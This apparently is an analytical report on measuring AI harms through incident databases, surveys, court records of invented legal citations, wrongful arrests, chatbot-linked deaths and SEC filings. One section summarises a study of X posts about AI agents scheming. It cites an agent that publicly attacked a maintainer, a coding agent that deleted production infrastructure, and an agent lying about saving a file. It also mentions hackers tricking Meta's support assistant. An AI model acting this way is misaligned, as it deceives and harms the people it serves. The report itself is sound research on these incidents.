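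The upper limit is about 590 times the lower one. Under the paper's own rule, a quantity can't reasonably be estimated if its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The researchers still classified the risk as escalating because both the AIID count and losses to imposter scams were rising. But losses to all imposter scams rose by only 9% from 2023 to 2024, and that figure doesn't show how much of the increase involved a cloned voice.

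### What surveys could add

Complaint records omit victims who told nobody, but a survey of a random sample of the public can include them. The 4.8% figure depends on surveys for this reason.

The surveys behind the current estimates of AI harm mostly don't measure harm. The Pew Research Center data in the April estimate of chatbot use cover why people use ChatGPT. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the insurance paper, cites surveys in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors, and more than 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. These figures don't measure how many businesses had suffered from errors. Surveys of executives by consultancies or insurers also need particular caution, because the sample often comes from the firm's own contacts and the findings may help sell its services.

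Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 AI risk professionals, 29 of whom they had also consulted for the project. The survey was a sensible way to find out whether such professionals want better data on incidents, which they do, but the sample can't show how often AI harms people.

Even a random survey would be unreliable for rare harms. The estimate of 1.24 million pig-butchering victims equals about 0.5% of the 249 million US adults who use the internet. A survey of 1,000 people would therefore find about five victims, but could easily find two or nine by chance. If 1% of non-victims misunderstood the question and answered yes, the survey would record about 15 victims instead of five, tripling the estimate.

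Larger samples would reduce errors caused by chance, but not those caused by misunderstanding. To reduce misunderstanding, surveys would have to ask about concrete events, such as a call from a relative's voice that turned out to be fake, rather than whether AI had harmed the respondent. Surveys of firms could similarly ask whether an AI agent had deleted data or paid the wrong person in the past year. Surveys would still miss some harms, because a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her can't report it in a survey either.

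### Where the researchers decline to estimate

Mengesha and colleagues decided that, for two kinds of harm, the evidence was not enough to tell even whether the harm was rising or falling. One is AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial companies with at least 1,000 employees. They found one matching entry in AIID for 2023 and three for 2024, and none in AIM for 2023 and two for 2024. They draw no trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either period.

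The researchers looked for a substitute in Verizon's annual reports on data breaches, which listed 87 breaches at large financial organisations in 2023 and 117 in 2024. Those figures don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest, so in the later version of the paper the researchers assumed that practically every sophisticated attack now involves AI. Even then, the trends conflicted. Breaches at large organisations fell between the periods they compared, while breaches across the whole sector rose by about 40%. The researchers suggest that government authorities, to whom financial companies report breaches directly, may already have enough data to settle the question.

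The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, documented two wrongful arrests a year from 2022 to 2024 that followed a false face-recognition match, counting only cases that reached a court or the press. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 face-recognition searches between 2018 and April 2023. The two numbers differ by about four orders of magnitude, but a search need not lead to an arrest, and state and local police, who do most of this work, publish no comprehensive count of their searches.

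In April the researchers classified face-recognition arrests and deepfake investment scams as escalating, but they later withdrew both verdicts and called the trends unclassifiable. That was the right decision on this evidence, and it means that no one outside the organisations involved can say whether the risk is rising or falling for several of the harms people worry about most.

### Posts about misbehaving agents

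Users also report AI failures to each other on social media. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, where a system acted against its user's wishes or concealed something, but not necessarily both.

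The researchers collected posts that contained a term for AI, along with a word for scheming or an expression of alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. They used a cheap language model to remove the obviously irrelevant posts, then a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the screenshots and score the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. They kept posts that scored at least 5, then merged those about the same event.

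| Stage (12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026) | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

In one incident, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected the code. In another, a coding agent deleted an organisation's entire production infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. Most of the cases were much less serious, and many of the losses were recoverable.

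The X search found 698 incidents in five months, which is a lot for a single website given that the AIID had collected 1,460 in total by spring 2026. However, the comparison overstates the X search's yield, because the AIID's rules might well class an agent's lie about having saved a file as a product error rather than an incident. The X total also depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score for cases where the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or credibility was in doubt. A cut-off of 6 would leave only 182.

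The scoring seems reasonably sound. On a test set of 52 posts, agreement between the model and the human consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the two human reviewers. But the model and the reviewers saw only what the user had posted, so a convincing fake screenshot could fool all of them.

The researchers used software to merge posts about the same incident. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts. The software also wrongly merged six posts about Claude deleting data, which the researchers found described six separate incidents. They checked every group of three or more posts by hand but not the pairs, so the count may still miss a few distinct incidents.

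The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and the number that mentioned AI alongside a negative reaction by 1.3, so a general increase in complaints about AI can't explain the rise. Wider use of agents could explain it, because several new agent products came out during those months. The researchers don't claim they can separate that from a change in how the models behave, and they have no count of the tasks agents carried out.

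Shaffer Shane and colleagues think their figure is almost certainly too low. Many people who see an agent misbehave won't post about it, confidentiality often prevents developers at companies from sharing transcripts, and less technical users may not recognise the misbehaviour. X also has many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents are probably over-represented compared with systems in hospitals or schools. The researchers say only AI developers' internal monitoring data could show how large the shortfall is.

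They also report that the AIID captured "only a small fraction" of their incidents. An exact figure would give a direct estimate of the share of publicly mentioned agent failures that the AIID covers.

### Incidents set against use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, tries to estimate harm from AI in general, as the self-harm estimate does for one kind of conversation. Insurers want a measure of harm relative to use, like deaths per mile driven. No such figure exists for AI, so the paper compares how fast two indices grew between 2023 and 2025.

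The incident index averages four series: AIID entries about generative AI, lawsuits about it, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as content removals and banned accounts. The usage index averages ChatGPT's and Gemini's user numbers, ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which gets double weight. By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index at 19.26 times:

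3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.20

Incidents per unit of use therefore appear to have fallen by about 80%. To check whether one unusual series caused the drop, the paper recalculates the ratio leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn. The ratio falls in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception leaves out both the AIID and the lawsuits, and is at least partly due to missing data for 2023.

This shows that the fall doesn't depend on any one source, but the sources may still not measure harm. A banned account may be a harm the company prevented, and a company that spends more on moderation will find more to remove. For this reason, the paper describes its incident index as a weak measure.

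The AIID series has the opposite problem if, as the paper suggests, routine failures attract less and less coverage. AIID entries about generative AI roughly doubled over the two years while companies' spending on models grew 25-fold, so entries per dollar fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. If coverage halved in that time, the true rate fell only to about 17% of its 2023 level. Coverage would have had to shrink by a factor of more than 11 to explain the entire drop. That seems unlikely for deaths and public scandals, but more plausible for failures inside companies, which have always had reason to keep quiet about them.

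OpenAI's figures allow the only comparison within a single company, and they don't depend on press coverage. From 2024 to 2025, its moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and its messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. The real improvement could be larger, because better detection would raise the moderation figures. But if the news-based ratios fell partly because journalists lost interest, harm per use fell by less than the headline 80%.

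## What lawsuits and court records show

A complaint to the FBI or a post on X gives one person's account, which usually nobody tests. In a lawsuit, the opposing side has strong reason to dispute the account, and a judge can order both sides to produce evidence. Courts also keep records of cases that journalists don't cover, so those records can be used to check databases that depend on the news.

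### What a court file adds

A US lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened. The complaint usually isn't sworn, though a court can punish a lawyer who signs one without a factual basis. If the judge lets the case go ahead, it moves to discovery, where each side has to hand over relevant documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. Most civil cases end before a judge or jury makes findings of fact.

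An entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can rest entirely on a complaint, the first stage of a lawsuit. One entry on the database's *Enterprise AI systems* page concerns NaviHealth software that reportedly led patients to leave care facilities too early and pay large bills themselves. Its source is a lawsuit in Minnesota. The complaint proves that somebody made this claim, but not that the software caused the discharges.

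Atherton and McGregor tell editors to word such entries as allegations, even after a settlement in which the defendant admits nothing. A settlement can therefore leave it permanently unclear whether the alleged harm happened. Counting every complaint as a harm will include some that never happened, but counting only harms confirmed by a judgment will miss most of the real ones.

A court ruling may not establish whether AI was used. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1447* describes a US appeals court that sanctioned two lawyers after reportedly finding more than two dozen fake citations in their briefs. The court asked whether they had used generative AI, and they reportedly didn't answer. In a London housing case on the database's *Courts* page, a barrister cited five fictitious cases and denied using generative AI. The judges treated AI as one of two possible explanations.

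Litigants can use discovery to obtain material that reporters have no power to demand. The same page includes a lawsuit over a 2020 explosion in Houston that killed three people. An expert for the manufacturer 3M reportedly used ChatGPT to generate much of his report, after prompting it to show that 3M was "0% at fault". The report led to extensive discovery and scrutiny at trial. Without litigation, a prompt like that would normally stay private. However, the case concerns a user's conduct rather than a developer's silence about a known fault.

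### Invented citations: courts against the AIID

Court records are most useful for measuring AI failure when the failure affects the courts themselves. Language models sometimes invent legal precedents, and judges who catch one in a filing tend to write about it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, collects these decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods, apart from a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin had collected 2,334 cases by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

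*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that the AIID added from May to July 2026. Nineteen of them come under legal, policy, journalism and other formal-record failures. Of those 19, 11 are about courts and tribunals. The other eight include a system that misread graduates' names at a college ceremony and a US State Department map that mislabelled African countries.

Charlotin's total for the same three months has to be estimated from his quarterly figures, which Robert gives as 435 cases for the second quarter and 376 for the third. Two thirds of the second-quarter figure plus one third of the third-quarter figure is about 415.

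11 / 415 ≈ 2.7%

Charlotin's list grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May to 2,184 on 10 October, an average of about 460 every three months. That rate would make the ratio 2.4%, nearly the same as the previous estimate.

Both figures compare the AIID's additions with Charlotin's cases from roughly the same months, without matching individual cases. A stricter comparison would count only AIID entries whose incident date falls between May and July. Only one of the 11 does, a 6 May filing in a case about the Trump administration's layoffs. That gives 0.2%, which is too low because the AIID dates most of these incidents by when the lawyer filed the document, and a court often takes months to rule on it. The gap was over five months in *United States v. Farris* and over seven in *LNU v. Blanche*.

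Grouping several cases into one entry doesn't explain the shortfall. One of the 11 entries covers two extradition appeals in which the Crown Prosecution Service, England's public prosecutor, reportedly cited false cases, but counting those separately raises the ratio only to 2.9%. The AIID can also record an incident as a variant of an earlier one, but Atherton and McGregor advise against this where the AI system is unknown. The system is usually unknown. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's file and found that it listed the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers.

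Scope doesn't explain the gap either, because the AIID's rules treat a fake citation as an incident once it reaches a court. In each of these cases, a judge had noticed the falsehood, linked it to AI and put that in a decision, so the failure had already been detected, attributed, recorded and disclosed. Nearly all the loss happened at capture, probably because of the labour involved. Adding all 415 cases would have made the AIID's three-month batch almost four times as large, and an engineer would learn little from another fake precedent after the first few hundred. But Charlotin's file is free to download and reuse, so anyone who wants a count rather than a set of examples can fill most of this gap with little work.

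The OECD's monitor undercounts here, although repeated stories inflate its count elsewhere. *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2025) is a single entry that covers several lawyers in at least two states.

### Whose fake citations get in

Charlotin's list also provides a sample of events that mostly never became news, which arguments about news bias usually lack. Vaquill counted 1,492 US cases in Charlotin's file on 12 October, 885 of them from people representing themselves. Applying the shares of self-represented and other cases to the estimate of 415 gives a rough coverage figure for each group.

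| Who made the error | Charlotin, May–July (estimated) | Added to the AIID | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves, US | about 170 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Lawyers and others, US | about 115 | 8 | 7% |
| Anyone, outside the US | about 130 | 2 | 1.5% |

A lawyer's error was roughly 12 times as likely to get into the AIID as a self-represented litigant's. The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the AIID had drawn its nine US cases at random from Charlotin's, it would have included one or no self-represented litigants less than 1% of the time.

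Prominence also seems to affect which cases reach the AIID. The eight lawyers' cases include filings by Sullivan & Cromwell and Boies Schiller, two of the best-known American firms. The one self-represented litigant was appealing in an Arizona probate case. Most of the recorded US cases of invented citations come from people without a lawyer, but an analyst with only the AIID would conclude that the problem is careless lawyers.

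The figure for other countries may make the AIID look more complete than it is, because Charlotin told Robert that his own coverage is strongest in the United States, where court information is easier to get. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) is a second list for Britain and includes both confirmed and suspected cases. Matching it against Charlotin's British entries would allow a rough capture-recapture estimate of how many published cases both lists have missed. The estimate would probably be too low, because the lists aren't independent.

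### How many the courts miss

Charlotin's total is a minimum for invented citations, because a fake case is counted only if somebody looks it up and fails to find it. Often the other side does this, as when Walmart's legal team flagged the fake cases in a Wyoming lawsuit listed on the AI Incident Database's *Judicial integrity* page. A litigant whose opponent has no lawyer, or doesn't show up, is much less likely to face that check.

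In August 2024, India's National Company Law Tribunal let insolvency proceedings go ahead against the company Essel Infraprojects, reportedly relying on six precedents that were invented or materially wrong. An appellate tribunal upheld the ruling. India's Supreme Court later threw out both decisions, according to a July 2026 entry by the OECD, *Indian Supreme Court Overturns Rulings Based on Fake AI-Generated Legal Precedents* (2026). By then the error had stood for nearly two years, and it would probably still stand if the company had given up after its first appeal.

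The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* put Charlotin's US cases at about 720 federal and 340 state. State courts hear the great majority of American lawsuits, and many people use them without a lawyer, so one would expect far more state cases than federal ones. Federal decisions are easier to search, which probably explains much of the difference.

Scientific publishing has a better measure of invented citations, because researchers there have checked references instead of waiting for a complaint. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the citations from 2025 were invented. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Courts may catch a larger share because briefs, unlike scientific papers, face opposing counsel. Researchers could find out by drawing a random sample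 of briefs and looking up every case they cite. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools they could use.

Charlotin doubts that the problem is large. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. His count of decisions fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but the latest figures are incomplete. His list grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, while the quarterly figures account for only about 700 decisions from that period. The other 175 or so must be older decisions that he found late. If he later finds half that many more from the third quarter, its total will match the first quarter's.

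### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

The same calculation doesn't work for deaths. A judge who finds a fake precedent has seen the harm directly, but in a wrongful-death suit the court has to decide whether the person would have died without the chatbot, which can take years and may never happen. The number of suits is therefore only the number of families who believe a chatbot contributed to a death and who found a lawyer to argue it. It could be higher or far lower than the number of deaths that chatbots caused.

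The AIID's titles reflect this uncertainty. Atherton groups 11 of the May to July entries under chatbots and risks of self-harm, violence or dangerous advice, and every title has some form of "allegedly" or "reportedly". Four concern killings or a suicide in which someone had used ChatGPT beforehand:

| Event | Date | Approximate time until the AIID added it |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide and assault in Readfield, Maine | February 2025 | 15 months |
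| Mass shooting at Florida State University | April 2025 | 13 months |
| Suicide of Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal | July 2025 | 1 year |
| Killing of doctoral students at the University of South Florida | April 2026 | 1 month |

These delays include both the time before ChatGPT's alleged role became public and the time editors then took to get to it. Atherton notes that the batch includes chatbot harms the press had reported earlier. A mass shooting makes national news within the hour, but its connection to a chatbot comes out later, if at all, when someone reads the conversations.

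After a killing, police have a reason and the power to search the suspect's devices. After a suicide there may be no criminal investigation, so relatives often have to find the conversations and recognise what they mean. They may not have the password, or may not want to look. Chatbot-linked suicides are therefore probably harder to identify than chatbot-linked killings, even if they are more common. Counting lawsuits can't correct for this, because families who never saw the messages have no basis for suing.

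An AI company may know about a warning sign before anyone outside it does. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said that the suspect had earlier described gun violence to ChatGPT. According to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page, the company's systems reportedly flagged the chats, and staff reviewed them and banned the account. OpenAI didn't alert the police at the time because, it said, it saw no credible and imminent threat. It reportedly contacted them only after the attack. OpenAI therefore had a record of the chats before anyone died, but the record became public because of the shooting, not a court order. Outsiders would probably never have heard of the ban if the user had hurt nobody, or had hurt someone without making the news.

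### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Wrongful arrests that start with a software match can be hard to count, even though every arrest immediately creates an official record. The record may show that prosecutors dropped the charges without mentioning that software picked out the suspect.

The cases that surface tend to involve people with unusually good proof of innocence. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, reportedly relied on a face-recognition match to identify a Tennessee woman as a fraud suspect, and she spent nearly six months in jail. She got out after her lawyer produced records indicating that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to the AI Incident Database's *Judicial integrity* page. New York police arrested Trevis Williams over an indecent exposure in Union Square and held him for more than two days. His phone data pointed to his innocence, according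 to the database's *Judicial system* page, and he reportedly looked noticeably different from the man they wanted. The case was dismissed.

Someone who was at home alone on the day of the crime has no such records. She might plead guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail, and her conviction would then make the match look correct. Even if prosecutors drop the case, her lawyer has little reason to find out how the police got her name unless she plans to sue.

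The delays are longer for wrongful arrests than for chatbots. The AI Incident Database's May to July batch contained two such arrests. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in Maryland in June 2021 took almost five years to get into the database, and Robert Dillon's in Florida in August 2024 took almost two. The American Civil Liberties Union's counts of such arrests for past years may therefore still rise.

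Researchers can't calculate a coverage ratio here either, because the civil rights group and the AIID find their cases in much the same places. Police could provide a better list if departments had to log every face-recognition search and note whether an arrest followed. Researchers could then check each arrest that ended in dismissal.

### Cases that leave no public file

A person needs a legal claim, evidence and usually a lawyer before a court will record anything. Lawyers paid a share of the winnings look for large damages, so they are more likely to take a case about a death than one about a loan that cost somebody an extra $300. Class actions partly solve this by combining many small claims. The AIID's May to July batch includes *Keller v. UDR*, a suit alleging that an apartment owner used the software company RealPage's algorithms to set rents in San Diego. Tenants can see their rent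 but not how the landlord set it, so this kind of diffuse harm rarely has a named victim or an identifiable defendant unless someone sues.

Arbitration keeps many consumer and employment disputes out of court. A company's terms of service can require customers to take complaints to a private arbitrator, whose hearings are closed and whose decisions usually stay confidential. These clauses often rule out class actions too, which affects small claims most because few people will pay to arbitrate a $300 claim.

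The earlier a company settles, the less the public record shows. If it settles before the plaintiff files suit, the record contains nothing. If it settles soon after, the complaint stays on file, but the company's documents don't become public, and the plaintiff may have agreed not to discuss the case. A settlement shortly before trial leaves more on record, because by then the parties have often attached emails and testimony to their motions. A company with damaging documents therefore has good reason to settle early, so the cases that go furthest may be those in which companies have the least to hide.

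Documents can stay secret even when a case continues. Parties normally exchange them directly rather than through the court, often under a protective order that limits who may see them. If a party files a document with the court, a judge can seal it to protect a trade secret or a child's identity. AI cases often raise both concerns, since the evidence may include a developer's unpublished safety tests or a teenager's private conversations.

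Counting all AI lawsuits wouldn't solve these problems. George Washington University's database of AI litigation is useful for finding cases, but it mixes copyright claims against developers with claims of physical injury. One accident can produce several suits, and a single class action can represent millions of people. The AIID avoids counting the same accident more than once by attaching later lawsuits to the original incident. For a class action, a researcher has to read the complaint to see how many people the plaintiffs claim to represent, then judge how many of them the system harmed.

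## What listed companies tell investors

A company can settle a claim quietly, but if its shares trade in the United States, it must still tell investors about risks that would matter to them. It does this in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and can face fines or lawsuits if those filings mislead. The filings are among the few public records in which companies have to describe the risks of their own AI systems. In autumn 2026, two teams of researchers compared them with the incident databases and found that companies often warn of AI risks in general terms but hardly ever report that something has gone wrong.

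### Material risk and the main filings

Whether a company has to disclose something depends largely on whether it is material. Information is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor deciding whether to buy or sell the shares. For an event that may never happen, such as a defeat in court, materiality depends on both its probability and the size of the loss.

US companies file an annual report on Form 10-K. Its Risk Factors section must cover the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky", according to the rule as quoted by National Law Review. Recent filings by Fortune 500 companies contain an average of 13 pages of risk-related material, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2025). Companies update their risk factors in quarterly reports on Form 10-Q.

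A company must announce some events before its next periodic report, in a current report on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* lists triggers such as bankruptcy, a large write-down and the departure of a chief executive. The form has an item for material cyberattacks but none for AI incidents, so an AI failure tends to reach an 8-K only if it has a consequence that the form covers or the company volunteers it under "Other Events".

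According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), 72% of S&P 500 companies now name AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern is damage to the company's reputation, which 38% mention. These figures count warnings, and a company can warn of a risk for years without telling investors about an incident.

### Matching incidents to filings

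*Whose Risks Count?*, by Allmendinger and colleagues, identifies 2,230 incidents in which an SEC-registered company had provided or deployed the AI system, out of the 9,001 merged from the three public databases. In 1,901 of the 2,230, a company had an annual report in force before the incident and filed another periodic report afterwards, so the two reports could be compared.

The researchers collected 18,229 filings (3,334 annual, 7,604 quarterly and 7,291 current reports) by 328 companies, dating from January 2015 to September 2026. From the Risk Factors sections they extracted 7,495 passages that mention AI or an AI system, such as a chatbot or Tesla's Autopilot. Only 2,367 named a harm that AI could cause. The others were about business matters such as competition and investment.

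A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then assigned each incident and passage one of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, and had to support every label with a quotation. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of the incidents and every passage in which Opus had found an AI harm. A person checked 100 incidents and 100 passages.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa between the larger model and the person was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages. Kappa between the two models was 0.88–0.90 for the risk type and 0.66–0.84 for who had deployed the system. The risk type matters most because the comparison depends on it. Both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes, so the larger model's agreement with the person is more reassuring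 than its agreement with the other model, though the person checked only a small sample.

An incident from November 2024 shows how the matching works. A graduate student asked Google's Gemini chatbot about the problems of ageing adults, and it told the student to "please die". Alphabet, Google's parent company, had included "harmful content" in a list of risks from its AI work in its January 2024 annual report, and it repeated the phrase in the next one, in February 2025. The researchers therefore count the risk as disclosed both before and after the incident. The only change to the list was the addition of "violation of rights of publicity", so investors learned nothing from it about the message to the student.

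In the other incident, independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms, which put their income and press freedom at risk. Neither annual report named a matching risk type, so the study counts this risk as never disclosed. Alphabet did warn in January 2024 that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", but the researchers don't count a warning that vague. Excluding it is reasonable because it would fit almost anything, but this means a risk can be counted as "never disclosed" even if the company mentioned effects on society without specifying them.

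### Disclosed risks and reported incidents

The table shows whether companies named the risk type of each incident before and after it happened. The "after" row also includes incidents that the company reported directly.

| | Named before the incident | Not named before |
|---|---|---|
| Named or reported after | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Neither named nor reported after | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

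So for half of the incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk. This result counts only warnings about risks. Allmendinger and colleagues separately counted the incidents that companies reported and found 33 out of 1,901, or 1.7%. Companies disclosed 27 in current reports and six in periodic ones.

The 1.7% is the figure to use for incident reporting, and it uses a fairly generous definition. A current report counted if it described the incident in any words, or if it covered a resulting recall, lawsuit or investigation, or a fix that the company linked to the incident.

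Companies seldom added to their risk warnings after an incident. In 378 of the 845 cases where the filings already covered that type of risk, the company left the passage unchanged. In another 368, it made changes that added nothing about the risk. Only 23 revisions named the technology, product or harm involved, as Tesla did in July 2022 when it mentioned its Full Self-Driving feature after a fatal crash.

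A company can revise a risk warning after an AI failure without telling investors what happened. In April 2026 hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into letting them take over Instagram accounts. Meta had warned in January that its AI projects "may introduce" vulnerabilities, and in its next quarterly report it wrote that they "have introduced" them. An investor would have to compare the two documents to notice the change, and the revised passage doesn't mention the accounts.

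An earlier study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), found about the same rate. It matched 307 AIID incidents to 21 listed companies and searched the companies' filings from the 12 months after each incident. Only four incidents (1.3%) had a disclosure specific to the incident, and another three appeared only through a legal consequence such as a lawsuit. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only generic language, which matched both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 cases. The 1.3% here and the 1.7% above don't independently confirm each other, because both studies use AIID entries and both are dominated by a few big technology companies.

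Both rates may be somewhat low. Chincholikar and Chawla found three incidents with a specific or legal disclosure within six months and seven within twelve. Extending the search to 24 months added none. Allmendinger and colleagues mostly stopped at the next periodic report, or 90 days after the incident's date in the database. If a longer search raised their count in the same proportion, the total would be about 77 incidents, or 4%.

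The search could also have missed some disclosures, so Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 incidents and found none that had been overlooked. But only 20 of the 40 came from the 278 incidents with generic language. With no misses in 20, the miss rate in that group could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even at that rate, companies would have disclosed only about 15% of the incidents or their legal consequences.

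### Which risks companies warn about

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which here include errors, malfunctions and attacks on AI systems. They did so for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, damage to the information environment and concentration of power. None of the 65 incidents that damaged the information environment fell under a disclosed risk type.

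Companies had warned investors in advance about the type of risk involved in 58% of incidents where they supplied the AI system, but in only 24% where they used someone else's. Filings are therefore a particularly weak source on companies that use AI systems they didn't supply, such as employers that buy screening software.

The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. It fell because incidents with a disclosed risk type rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70, while those with an undisclosed type stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter.

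Much of that rise came from companies adding warnings at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a type of risk. Of these, 94% were in 2023 or later, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous 12 months. Once a company has added a sentence about a type of risk, every later incident of that type at the company counts as disclosed. This has a large effect for a company with as many incidents as Alphabet, which was involved in 165 of the 307 system failures from 2024 to 2026 with a disclosed risk type.

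Better warnings don't seem to have led companies to disclose more incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla found no increase over time, although a trend would be hard to detect with only seven cases.

### Costs to the company and harms to others

Allmendinger and colleagues explain the pattern by who is harmed. US filings follow *financial materiality*, under which a company discloses what matters to its investors. Harm to other people appears in the filings only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost revenue for the company. Under *impact materiality*, a company would also disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it anything. *Double materiality* requires both kinds of disclosure.

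This would explain why companies warn about crashes but not about damage to public debate. The family of someone killed in a crash can sue the carmaker, but people usually have no claim against a search engine for lowering the quality of their news.

Among the thirteen companies that had incidents of both kinds, the share of incidents with an advance warning was 52 percentage points higher for system failures than for harms to society. At Alphabet, 66% of system failures had an advance warning, and none of the harms to society did. The gap therefore isn't just a difference between open and secretive companies.

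Chance doesn't explain the gap either. A company with a long list of risks will match many incidents by chance, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. Chance alone would have produced advance warnings for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. The actual figures were 62% and 1%, so long lists account for most of the apparent success with system failures but not for the near absence of warnings about harms to society.

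The reported incidents support the cost explanation more strongly than the warnings do. Two of the seven cases that Chincholikar and Chawla found involved large sums. The property company Zillow took charges of about $304 million to wind down a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its driverless-car company Cruise. The others were mostly lawsuits or regulatory matters. The 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content and the 57 involving errors by generative AI led to no such disclosures. The selection criteria partly explain this pattern, since a legal consequence was one way for a case to qualify, but the two large sums fit the cost explanation well.

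Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk in only 8 of 150 incidents, and Apple in 12 of 72, although the researchers judge that these incidents hurt the companies as well as workers or users. In 2018, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 Amazon workers in hospital. Amazon named no harm from AI in its annual report before the accident or in the one after, perhaps because such an accident costs it little relative to its revenue.

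The timing is also hard to explain by cost alone. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the risk type of 85% of incidents in which AI demeaned or discriminated against groups of people. Since then, the share has been 3%. New European rules may have raised the expected cost, but an increase large enough to explain this drop seems unlikely. A simpler explanation is that companies added similar lists of AI risks after ChatGPT's release.

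The 2% figure for harms to society depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24, the figure rose to 42%, because a warning about chatbot errors then counted as a warning about damage to the information environment. The figure for system failures stayed at 67%, so the gap narrowed to about 25 percentage points.

The cost explanation probably accounts for why companies report so few incidents and almost never mention society. It is less useful for explaining why they adopted particular warnings when they did. The researchers could see filings but not costs, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or had a cost that the company didn't disclose.

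### The case for leaving filings to investors

Arguably, none of this is a failing. Securities law exists to protect investors, and filings are not meant to be a register of accidents. Chincholikar and Chawla list several lawful reasons why a filing might omit an incident: it may be immaterial, the company may be indirectly involved, or the news may already be public. Neither study claims that any company broke the law.

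In December 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected a call from the agency's Investor Advisory Committee for AI-specific disclosures, because existing rules already require companies to report material AI matters, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) describes him warning that "disclosure checklists" are no substitute for the principle of materiality. The SEC does police the accuracy of what companies disclose. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

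The larger a company is, the more easily it can defend leaving an AI failure out of its filings. A $10 million loss from an AI failure is 1% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion, and investors would probably want to know about it. For a company with sales of $300 billion, it is about 0.003%, and few investors would care. This reasoning is sound as securities law, but it makes filings least informative about the companies whose systems reach the most people. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*.

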